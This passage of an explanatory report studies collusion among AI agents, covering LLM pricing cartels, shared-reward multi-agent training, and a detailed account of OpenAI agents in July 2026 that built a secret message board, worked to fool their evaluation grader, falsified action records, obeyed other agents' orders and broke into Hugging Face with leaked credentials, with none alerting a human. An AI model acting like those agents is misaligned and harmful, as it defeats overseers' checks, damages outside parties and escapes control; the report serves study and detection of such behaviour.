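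Four copies of GPT-5 nano obtained none of the gain, but only because they charged more than the joint-profit price and drove customers away. A low collusion score therefore doesn't mean that customers are getting a good deal. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a similar result from replacing sellers. Two GPT-6-Luna agents settled on collusive prices in three of five markets. After a fresh copy replaced one agent, both prices stayed in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 rounds. The newcomers started near the highest price they had been shown, so the replacement ended the collusion by raising prices even further.

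Whether different programs can collude depends on how they differ. Among the learning algorithms tested in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), prices were clearly high only when both sellers used the same one. Mixed pairs stayed close to the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program largely prevented collusion, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

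Lee found no significant difference overall in collusion between markets where sellers used different language models and markets where they all used the same one. Only the market with one seller from each of the four model families was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Having sellers use models from different vendors may therefore help customers, but it doesn't reliably protect them.

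In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them high, while the others undercut it by a few cents and took many of its customers. If sellers kept switching to whichever model earned the most, they would move towards DeepSeek, and an all-DeepSeek market is much less collusive than an all-Claude or all-Gemini one. Lee did not let the sellers switch, so this is a prediction from the measured profits. An operator that owned all four sellers would choose Claude instead. The same conflict between success within a group and success of the group appeared in Muir's cages.

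## Training a team of agents on one shared reward

Tian's operator rewrote the sellers' instructions to raise their joint profit but left the model unchanged. Developers of AI teams now often train the model on the team's results. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so any habits the model learns carry over to later tasks.

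### From a team's result to each agent's behaviour

Many recent systems build on a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The "group" in the name is a set of attempts at one question, not a team. The same team tries a question several times, and a grader scores each final answer. Attempt $j$, with score $R_j$, then receives an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

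Suppose a team tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training adjusts the weights to make the text from successful attempts more likely and the text from failures less likely. If every agent inherits the team's advantage, an agent that spent a successful attempt on a useless website gets the same +1.73 as the one that found the answer.

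Training on a shared reward works much like selection between groups. Each attempt corresponds to one of Muir's cages, and behaviour spreads when it is common in the attempts that earn more reward. All members of an attempt have the same advantage, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero and no agent can gain at its teammates' expense.

No group has to die out, because a failed attempt also changes the weights, and every team in the next round runs on the new ones. A team's members are often a single network given a different prompt for each role, so a selfish member cannot leave more copies than its teammates. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so every round produces new differences between attempts. Selection on groups otherwise has trouble maintaining such differences.

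Reinforcement learning also differs from breeding because it credits an agent's actions rather than its ancestry. A breeder who picks a heavy quail copies all its genes, including those that made its relatives gentle cage mates. Reinforcement learning reinforces what an agent did in proportion to the reward that agent received. If agents are rewarded only for their own results, helping a teammate brings the helper no reward, even when both run on the same weights. If a developer instead compares whole models and keeps the one whose copies did best, this works like breeding, and selection can favor help between copies even without a shared reward.

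### How much of the reward to share

A developer can also mix individual and team rewards:

$$r_i = (1-t)\,\rho_i + t\,\bar\rho$$

Here $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average and $t$ is a number from 0 to 1. The formula is equivalent to $r_i = \bar\rho + (1-t)(\rho_i - \bar\rho)$. The team's average counts in full whatever the value of $t$, and raising $t$ only shrinks the differences between teammates' rewards. Raising $t$ therefore weakens selection within groups and leaves selection between groups unchanged.

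Suppose five agents each have a 0.2 chance of succeeding at their own task, and each success earns a reward of 1, so the team's expected reward is 1.0. If one agent gives up its task to gather information for the others, their chances rise to 0.35 each, and the team's expected reward rises to 1.4. The gatherer's own expected reward falls from 0.2 to 0, while the average across all five agents rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

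| $t$ | Reward for doing its own task | Reward for gathering information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Gathering earns $0.28t$, so training reinforces the sacrifice when $t$ exceeds 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold. In a team of five, an agent's reward weights its own result by $1 - t + t/5$ and each teammate's result by $t/5$. The ratio of the second weight to the first, $t/(5-4t)$, corresponds to relatedness. The sacrifice lowers the agent's own result by 0.2 and raises its teammates' results by 0.6 in total, so it increases the agent's reward when the ratio is above one third, which means a $t$ above 0.71. With full sharing the ratio is 1, and the agents value a teammate's success as much as their own.

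Full sharing makes learning noisier. If the five agents succeed or fail independently, four fifths of the variance in the team's total comes from the other four, so a single result is weak evidence of what any one agent did. The noise averages out over enough attempts, but that can take a lot of training. A counterfactual baseline reduces the noise by comparing the team's result with an estimate of what it would have been had the agent acted differently. In the example, the gatherer would get credit for the 0.4 extra successes. With more precise credit, a team learns faster to do whatever its score rewards, good or bad.

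### Harm that the reward leaves out

If the gatherer overloads a small website and its owner loses 10, neither $\rho_i$ nor $\bar\rho$ changes, so the threshold stays at 0.71. The owner is in the same position as the customer in the first section. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses the term "altruism" for rewards that mix an agent's own result with the group's average, because an agent that harms the collective then lowers its own reward. But the collective includes only the agents in the average.

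The developer could deduct a penalty from the gatherer's own reward, but sharing rewards also dilutes penalties. When $t$ is 0.8, a penalty of 0.07 is enough to make gathering unprofitable. When $t$ is 1, the gatherer bears only a fifth of the penalty, so the full penalty has to exceed 0.4, the team's entire net gain. Combining a joint reward with a penalty for visible coordination can also favour hidden coordination.

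### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The best-known early use of this formula was in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game over ten months by playing against itself. Five copies of one network controlled the heroes, and an extra input identified each copy's hero. The developers called $t$ "team spirit" and raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 during training.

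Heroes earned rewards for many events besides winning. A hero got 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and lost 1 if it died. Suppose a hero dies so that a teammate can collect 400 gold, which earns the teammate a reward of 2.4. Ignoring other consequences, the sacrifice raises the dying hero's reward only if team spirit is above 0.78. OpenAI Five's training therefore discouraged such sacrifices at first and encouraged them by the end.

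Berner and colleagues started team spirit low so that each hero would get a clear signal about its own play while it learned the basics. In short comparison runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected 1.0 to work best later, since it rewards what they wanted, but these runs covered only early training. A second full training run matched the original's skill with team spirit no higher than 0.8. The evidence for starting low is therefore stronger than the evidence for ending at 1.0.

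In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, including 3,140 games its opponents abandoned.

The opposing team's losses counted as gains, because the developers subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's. Heroes therefore benefited from harming their rivals, as in Choi and Bowles's wars. The game itself works this way, and a network that can only play Dota has no outsiders besides the opposing team to treat well or badly.

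### Altruistic motives that evolved

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used evolution to set how much agents cared about one another. They trained a population of 50 agents that played in groups of five. One game was Cleanup, which Zeng and Rudzicz later used, where agents pick apples and clean a river. The other was Harvest, where apples grow back only if some are left nearby. Players could also fine one another, which lowered their own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

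Each agent had two networks. A policy network chose its moves, and a small reward network added a bonus to its reward from collecting apples, based on how well all five players had recently done. This bonus could make other players' apples rewarding to the agent. The five players in each game had different policy networks but shared one reward network. The policy networks learned during play, and the program copied the ones that earned the most for themselves. It copied reward networks according to the total earned by all five players.

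| Version | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | About 0 | About 400 |
| Own reward network, selected on own score | No better | Moderately better |
| Own reward network, cooperators matched with cooperators | Very high | Very high |
| Shared reward network, selected on group score | Very high | Very high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The shared reward networks did about as well as a dislike of inequality that researchers designed by hand in an earlier study. Matching cooperators with each other did not help when the agents had no reward networks. The network that evolved in Cleanup was simple, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as making other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves.

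They attribute the success to a shared reward function that evolved according to the group's score. But unlike in the individual version, the players all have the same reward network, and selection uses the group's total score. If all five players share a network and meet at random, ranking the networks by the score of one randomly chosen player would on average give the same order as ranking them by the total. The players' having the same motives as their partners may therefore matter more than the use of the group score, much as individual selection worked in the quail because they lived with relatives.

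Wang and colleagues also point out that this is not standard multilevel selection, because the pairing of policy networks with reward networks keeps changing. They compare the reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the people who hold it. In these games the evolved norm was prosocial, but everyone it affected also counted toward the score.

### Who gets credit in teams of language models

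Most recent systems do research on the web. A main agent splits a question into parts, sends them to subagents that search separately, and combines their reports into an answer. The systems differ mainly in which agents they train and how they divide credit among them.

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model, with 4 billion weights, to fill in tables of facts by acting as both the main agent and up to ten subagents at a time. It used the simplest credit rule, giving every token from every agent the same advantage, based on the final table. Xu and colleagues chose this rule partly because a more complicated one might give the model something to exploit. They also averaged over the agents in each attempt, so that starting more subagents helped only if the answer improved.

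Training raised the team's score on WideSearch, a benchmark that measures how much of a table is correct, from 31.2% to 40.0%. A model trained on the same data to work alone scored 28.1%, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, scored 41.3% working alone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot distinguish a bad plan by the main agent from a mistake by a subagent.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-GRPO, a version of GRPO for teams in which the main agent and the subagents use separate models. Correct formatting determines 10% of a subagent's reward, the main agent's final answer determines 40%, and another language model's judgment of the subagent's work determines 50%. If the judge's score runs from 0 to 1, a subagent with correct formatting earns 0.6 for perfect work when the team fails and 0.5 for worthless work when the team succeeds.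 Hong and colleagues explain that more weight on the team's result would make the signal too noisy, while more weight on the judge would let subagents pursue high scores without improving the final answer. Training both models worked better than training only the main agent, which worked better than training a single agent.

The Chinese company Moonshot avoided the problem in its model Kimi K2.5 by training only the main agent. Its method, PARL, keeps the subagents' weights fixed, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did. At first, the main agent earns extra rewards for starting subagents and for the subtasks they finish. The second reward discourages it from starting many subagents just to earn the first, without dividing the task usefully. Both extra rewards shrink to zero during training. The team's reward never changes the subagents, so any willingness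 they have to cooperate comes from their earlier training.

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train both roles on the team's result but filter the credit. Their method, LEAD-RL, uses a judge to label each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge sees the correct answer and the subagent's evidence, but not whether the team succeeded.

| Report | Credit if the team does well | Credit if the team does badly |
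|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Positive | None |
| Neutral | Positive | Negative |
| Harmful | None | Negative |

On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, this raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points compared with giving every agent the team's credit. It also shortened the longest chain of steps in a typical run by 24.5%, although the reward did not include speed.

A misleading report usually lowers the team's chances, so plain shared credit should eventually discourage it, and the filter mostly saves time. The filter matters more when the final grader can be fooled. If misleading reports regularly help wrong answers pass, more training on shared credit will strengthen the habit. Wu and colleagues' judge would deny the subagent that credit if it detected that the report was misleading, but the main agent would still get the full reward.

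Their system also checks its own work before answering. One verifier inspects each report and another inspects the final answer, but both run on the same weights as the agents they check. In the terms of the first section, the overseers belong to the in-group. This is fairly safe as long as training compares final answers with known correct ones, because a verifier that approves bad work then lowers the team's score. It would be much less safe on tasks where the verifier's approval was itself the score.

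According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), few methods train every language-model agent on an unchanged shared reward, as WideSeek-R1 does. Most either train only the planner or estimate each agent's contribution, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supplements the team's reward with a collaboration bonus and a delay penalty. Older results suggest that an unchanged shared reward can be enough. On a set of StarCraft tasks, agents that shared weights and learned from the team reward alone matched those trained with more complex rules for assigning credit. In a game of hide-and-seek, agents trained the same way learned to divide the work.

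### Help outside the training task

Team training makes agents better teammates on the tasks they train for. To explain what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, it is also important to know whether such training makes agents more helpful in general, or more willing to help their team at others' expense.

There is some evidence that the skills carry over to new tasks. Hong and colleagues trained on artificial questions, and the advantage of training both models held on three benchmarks of realistic web research. On seven standard question-answering tests, the WideSeek-R1 team averaged 59.0%, compared with 51.3% for the untrained team. But the single agent trained on the same data reached 57.0%, so most of that gain probably came from better searching rather than better teamwork.

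*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) addresses transfer more directly. Agents that share one model each hold part of the evidence for a decision. A message earns credit for how much it reduces the whole team's surprisal (roughly, its uncertainty), and a request earns credit for the reduction that a truthful reply would bring. Seven new collaboration tasks then test whether the trained model still shares useful information, but these tasks give agents no reason to choose between their team and someone else.

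Xu and colleagues also paired a trained main agent with untrained subagents, and trained subagents with an untrained main agent. Both mixed teams beat the fully untrained team by similar amounts, so the trained agents' contribution did not depend on having trained partners. However, the untrained partners were an earlier version of the same model, working on the same task.

All these tests score the quality of answers, so they would not detect whether the agents burden the websites they search or are willing to cover for a teammate's mistake. A model could learn at least three habits from team training: to help any agent it works with, to help only agents that share its reward, or to do whatever raises the score. During training, every agent it works with shares its reward and helping usually raises the score, so the three habits usually receive the same reward and training does not favor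 any of them.

To distinguish general helpfulness from loyalty to the team, researchers could train copies of one model on individual rewards and others on team rewards, then test both in the same new situations. In one, an agent could help a stranger but would gain nothing by it. In another, it would have to grade a former teammate's faulty work, and in a third, it could raise its team's score by making an outsider worse off. A model that had learned general helpfulness should help the stranger and refuse to exploit the outsider. If team training had taught loyalty to the team instead, the team-trained copies should grade the faulty work more leniently than the individually trained copies, even when leniency brought no reward.

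## The OpenAI agents that cooperated against their evaluation in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of those 700 were trying to find out how the test was graded so that they could cheat on it.

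On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a detailed account of what they found during six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a language model produces before it acts. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, along with a shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

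Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators warn that the model made mistakes in its reading and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Their counts of motives and behaviours are therefore rough.

### Tasks that no model could solve

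The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag.

OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

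About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, among other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

Agents had started leaving each other messages two months earlier, during training. On 12 May one of them needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared software store asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI accidentally erased these messages in early July, when it rebuilt the store after an outage.

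An early news report, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), describes the agents as copies that the model launched to work on a task. OpenAI's later account describes them as separate runs that discovered one another. The difference matters because copies launched for one task would have shared a goal from the start, whereas many of these agents had unrelated tasks.

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

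OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board, so they show how agents behaved after finding a group, but not how often an agent would look for one.

### A coordinator, owners and vetoes

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen a calculated flag, because they expected the grader to disqualify it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

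This mistake gave agents with different tasks a common interest. A general way to fool the grader would help every agent whose task was impossible, and once one agent posted it, all the others could use it. Such a method was a public good, like the shared pot in the games that language models played in earlier experiments.

The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator and directed work on replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with the records of agents' actions, and interfering with the grading. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to the coordinator.

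The group made progress that a single agent probably could not have made. For example, agents falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, though Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of falsification. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the grader.

To avoid interfering with one another, agents developed rules about who owned a shared resource and used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. In one case, the owner of a shared file had stopped responding and the file had disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It checked how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

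The rules often failed. One agent waited about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier plan, got no answer and went ahead. Other agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote their teammates' work.

Useful practices spread by imitation. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and this time the practice spread. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted keys for checking signatures, and a later wave of agents adopted the practice from what the earlier agents had left behind. This cultural evolution took hours, whereas Soltis and colleagues estimated centuries for norms in New Guinea.

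### The attack on Hugging Face

Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online and posted them on the board. The break-in began the next morning. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already established on the board and active during this period took part, some perhaps only briefly.

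OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something external probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

This was collusion in both senses defined here. Hugging Face was an outsider because harming it lowered no agent's score. The supposed grader was an overseer, and the agents worked together to defeat its purpose. Each agent had its own task to pass and they had no joint score in the test, unlike the two sellers whose instructions Tian tuned for their total profit. OpenAI says none of the agents' work improved the results.

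### Agents that gave up their own runs

Much of the group's research depended on what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments", in which an agent risked failing its own task to learn something for the others. Some agents tried to take down their own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it, though they could no longer solve their task if none did. Others arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had submitted their answer, when they would no longer be running and could not read it themselves.

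The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One recruit got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed because it thought it was poisoned. Another promised to take part but tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter replied that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The recruit hesitated, reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently went ahead. A third still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance. After others urged it to sacrifice itself, it reasoned "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and "Sacrifice rational", and gave in.

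Some of these experiments ended badly. On 9 July an agent volunteered to try to reset its own environment. It announced the test and promised to report back, but never did. About ten minutes later, other agents declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Most recruits thought they were giving up very little, because they were poisoned, nearly out of budget, or both. But a poisoned agent had, by definition, seen the correct flag and could have passed by submitting it. In at least one case, the recruiter asked for a deliberately wrong answer instead. The poisoned recruits were therefore giving up a probable pass that they believed was worthless. This was a large sacrifice in terms of their actual scores, which are what would count if a developer selected among them.

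An agent that called itself 49903 behaved differently when it thought it had something to lose. It had first proposed sending information about the grader to the board, and several agents near the end of their budgets quickly tried it. As its own submission approached, 49903 prepared a more ambitious version that might also have helped it pass. It then estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its attempt in more than 20%, and it thought the board already had good evidence on the main question. Minutes before submitting, it removed the setup.

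Other agents helped even when they didn't need the group. One that had already extracted the flag from its own target told the board that the calculated flag matched. Another expected its run to end as soon as its attack succeeded, so it would have no use for the information it was preparing, but it concluded, "Still add."

A selfish agent could have worked only on its own task and waited for others to find a way to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, although agents preferred work that also helped with their own task, and a few did only such work. Explicit trades of favours were rare. This is more cooperation than Willis and colleagues' results would suggest, since their simulated users did badly in groups of 64. But players in those games always gained by contributing less, whereas an agent with an impossible task had little else to do with its budget. The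 absence of free-riding is therefore weaker evidence of generosity here than it would be in an ordinary social dilemma.

### Motives for joining

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
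| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

About 60% of these agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% acted mainly to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

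Most of the agents evidently joined to cheat, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But the table doesn't show whether they wanted to cheat for themselves or for the group. Information about the scorer would have been useful to the whole board, so the 97 could include agents with either motive. The count also covers only the decision to join the attack. Agents gave other help, such as sharing tools and passing on notes before their runs ended, without any clear benefit to themselves.

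### Doubts about the attack

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Some models in Chen's experiment also became more tolerant of cheating when their group excused it.

Approval from one agent could also lead another to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not do real harm. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to approve the action.

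A few agents refused. One reasoned, "Clearly unethical. We won't," after reading about the attack on the board. Others set narrower limits. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the group whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the message because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. In this case, a rule that the agents had developed to coordinate their work also protected an outsider.

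Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, less than half a percent of the total, and none of them alerted a human. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to tell, and none of them looked for another way to reach a person. Some agents instead raised their concerns about the group's misconduct with the group, on the message board.

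### Why agents helped at their own expense

Ordinary cheating can explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why some of them spoiled their own attempts to help others. The four main explanations for this each predict differently which agents would make sacrifices.

| Explanation | Who should help most |
|---|---|
| Training with a collaboration tool | Agents trained to work with others, even if their tasks are now unrelated |
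| A shared team reward | Agents that expect the group to gain more than they lose |
| Obedience to other agents | Agents that receive an instruction, whatever it is worth to the group |
| Cheating with nothing to lose | Agents that think they can no longer pass |

OpenAI favours an explanation based on its official collaboration tool, which it trains its leading models to use to start subagents and exchange information with them. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other ways to communicate. OpenAI believes they were generalising from tasks in which collaboration had helped them. This would explain why agents reacted so excitedly to finding one another and started cooperating almost at once. It is less clear why a habit of exchanging information would lead an agent to end its own run.

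Some commentators therefore suspect that OpenAI trained teams of agents on a shared reward. If each agent had its own task, this training would have reinforced giving up that task whenever teammates gained more than the agent lost, as with the agent in the previous section that gathered information for four others. The agents might then have kept this habit in a test where they shared no reward. The hypothesis fits the agents that volunteered because they thought the group would benefit, including the reluctant recruit, which compared its own loss with the "expected aggregate". It is harder to explain 49903's decision this way, since even a modest discovery could have helped hundreds of agents. Its caution may have come partly from its belief that the board already had enough evidence.

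OpenAI used a shared reward for the Dota 2 team described in the previous section, but has not said that it used one for this model. Not every kind of team training would have the same effect. A subagent that only reports to a main agent submits no answer of its own, so it has no score to sacrifice. If it earns reward whenever the main agent succeeds, it could learn to do what it is told.

The third explanation is that agents treated messages on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues raise this possibility, and one of the researchers they spoke to pointed out that agents had sometimes trained to collaborate with other agents. A quarter of the agents in the table joined at least partly because of an assignment or the division of labour. Many of the most drastic sacrifices followed pressure from recruiters, and one recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective." OpenAI lists agents'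 adoption of one another's goals as one cause of the incident and is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

But agents did not obey every message. They vetoed proposals, ignored holds and occasionally left. The first agents that sent the board information about the grading were responding to an idea rather than an order, and the agent that started the board decided on its own to hand over its notes. Obedience explains the later, organised experiments better than it explains these early actions.

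The fourth explanation is that the agents were persistent cheaters with nothing left to lose. OpenAI found that several kinds of cheating became more common during the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely. A model with this history might well keep looking for a way to cheat when its task was impossible. This explanation also fits the choice of recruits and the withdrawal of 49903.

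An agent that cared only about its own score would have been indifferent between helping others and doing nothing once it believed the score was lost, so the agents that made sacrifices needed at least a weak inclination to help or to follow instructions. The most plausible explanation is that training made agents inclined to cooperate, a false belief about grading made them think they had little to lose by cooperating, and recruiters told them what to do. The evidence does not show how strong the inclination was, because few of the agents that made sacrifices thought they were giving up much.

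Researchers could separate these causes by putting copies of the model in the same situation and varying whether the agent can still pass, whether another agent tells it to make a sacrifice, and how many others would benefit. If obedience is the main cause, the instruction should have the largest effect. A model that had learned from a shared reward should respond to the number of beneficiaries, even without an instruction. Outsiders cannot test the research model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, but they could test GPT-5.6 Sol.

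Training did not produce behaviour that appears in every setting. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In it, attacks could be more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

### Signs of the same behaviour elsewhere

More evidence of collusion among OpenAI's agents appeared soon after the two reports. On 4 September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a small wiki run by German volunteers. The agents that wrote them identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on tasks that required looking things up on the web. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions. They also impersonated the site's moderators and noticed that its owner was deleting their messages.

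The investigators who found the posts believe these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If they are right, collusion did not depend on ExploitGym's impossible tasks or on the mistaken belief about its grader. That would support the idea that OpenAI's agents had learned a more general habit of improvising ways to work together. But either a collaboration tool or a shared reward could have taught them this habit, so the discovery doesn't help us choose between those explanations.

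Some of this behaviour may not require training at OpenAI. The AI Village is a project that runs 27 different models side by side, with internet access and a group chat. Its organisers argue in *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* that they had already observed many of the same dynamics. However, their agents talk through a channel that the organisers provided, so these observations can't settle whether other companies' models would build their own channel when they were supposed to be isolated, or spoil their own attempts for the sake of the agents they met there.

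### What training reinforced

The best evidence about how the behaviour arose comes from OpenAI's review of one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI used the agents' chains of thought to estimate how often they communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

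This could have happened even if OpenAI scored every agent separately. Suppose agents find other agents' notes in half of the attempts at a question, and answer correctly 60% of the time with the notes and 20% of the time without them. Scores then average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so the GRPO formula from the previous section gives attempts with notes an average advantage of +0.41 and attempts without them −0.41. If agents that read notes also tend to leave their own, training makes both more common, although only reading helped the agent that did it. Each additional note then makes reading more useful to later agents.

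Individual scores could not reinforce real sacrifices in the same way, because an agent that ruins an attempt it might have passed gets a lower score. On an impossible task, though, every attempt fails unless an agent cheats. If all attempts score 0, none is above or below the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages anything the agents did. A tendency to help others at one's own expense could therefore survive on the impossible tasks that brought agents to the board. OpenAI has not said whether it trained the model with GRPO, but other methods that compare attempts at the same task would have a similar limitation.

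Another possible, simpler explanation for the rise in serious communication is that agents later in training had more notes to find and more partners to answer them, because many runs shared the store where agents left notes. The rate could then have risen even if the model's own tendencies had stayed the same. OpenAI could test this by placing early and late versions of the model in identical environments with the same notes, but it has not reported doing so. OpenAI's explanation is still probably at least partly right, because the company also found individual cases in which agents earned reward for related kinds of cheating.

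Selection between groups requires a process that keeps or copies the more successful groups, so reinforcing cooperation is not the same thing. The July tests were evaluations, which measure a model instead of training it, and OpenAI did not choose agents to copy based on how well their group had done. The main message board replaced an earlier one within hours, but this happened because agents moved to the busier board, and nobody scored either one. Any selection that shaped the agents must have happened earlier, during training.

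Training is also the part the public knows least about. OpenAI says it trained models to collaborate, but it has not disclosed whether teammates shared a reward, how it divided credit between main agents and subagents, or how much of the training involved teams. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training from their report.

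The missing details affect what other developers should do. If OpenAI rewarded whole teams for their joint results, group-level optimization may have produced the collusion, and changing how teams share rewards could make it less likely. If OpenAI scored each agent separately, the agents learned to collude without a group score, and the same could happen to developers who avoid team rewards, wherever their agents can find one another.

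## How collusion among agents could be detected

Nobody yet knows which kinds of training lead agents to collude, so developers need ways to detect collusion when it happens. They can look at agents' results, compare agents' actions with their messages, examine the model's internals, or read its chain of thought. None of these methods easily distinguishes collusion from honest teamwork. Honest agents also share information, divide up work and trust each other's judgement, so a detector that reacts to coordination will raise many false alarms.

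### Prices that a competing seller would not choose

Economists looked for cartels in price data long before software set prices. A competing firm should not keep passing up an easy profit, so a firm that does may have agreed with its rivals not to compete. In 2022 Chassang and colleagues based a test for collusion in procurement auctions on this idea. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) summarise that test and extend the idea to pricing software.

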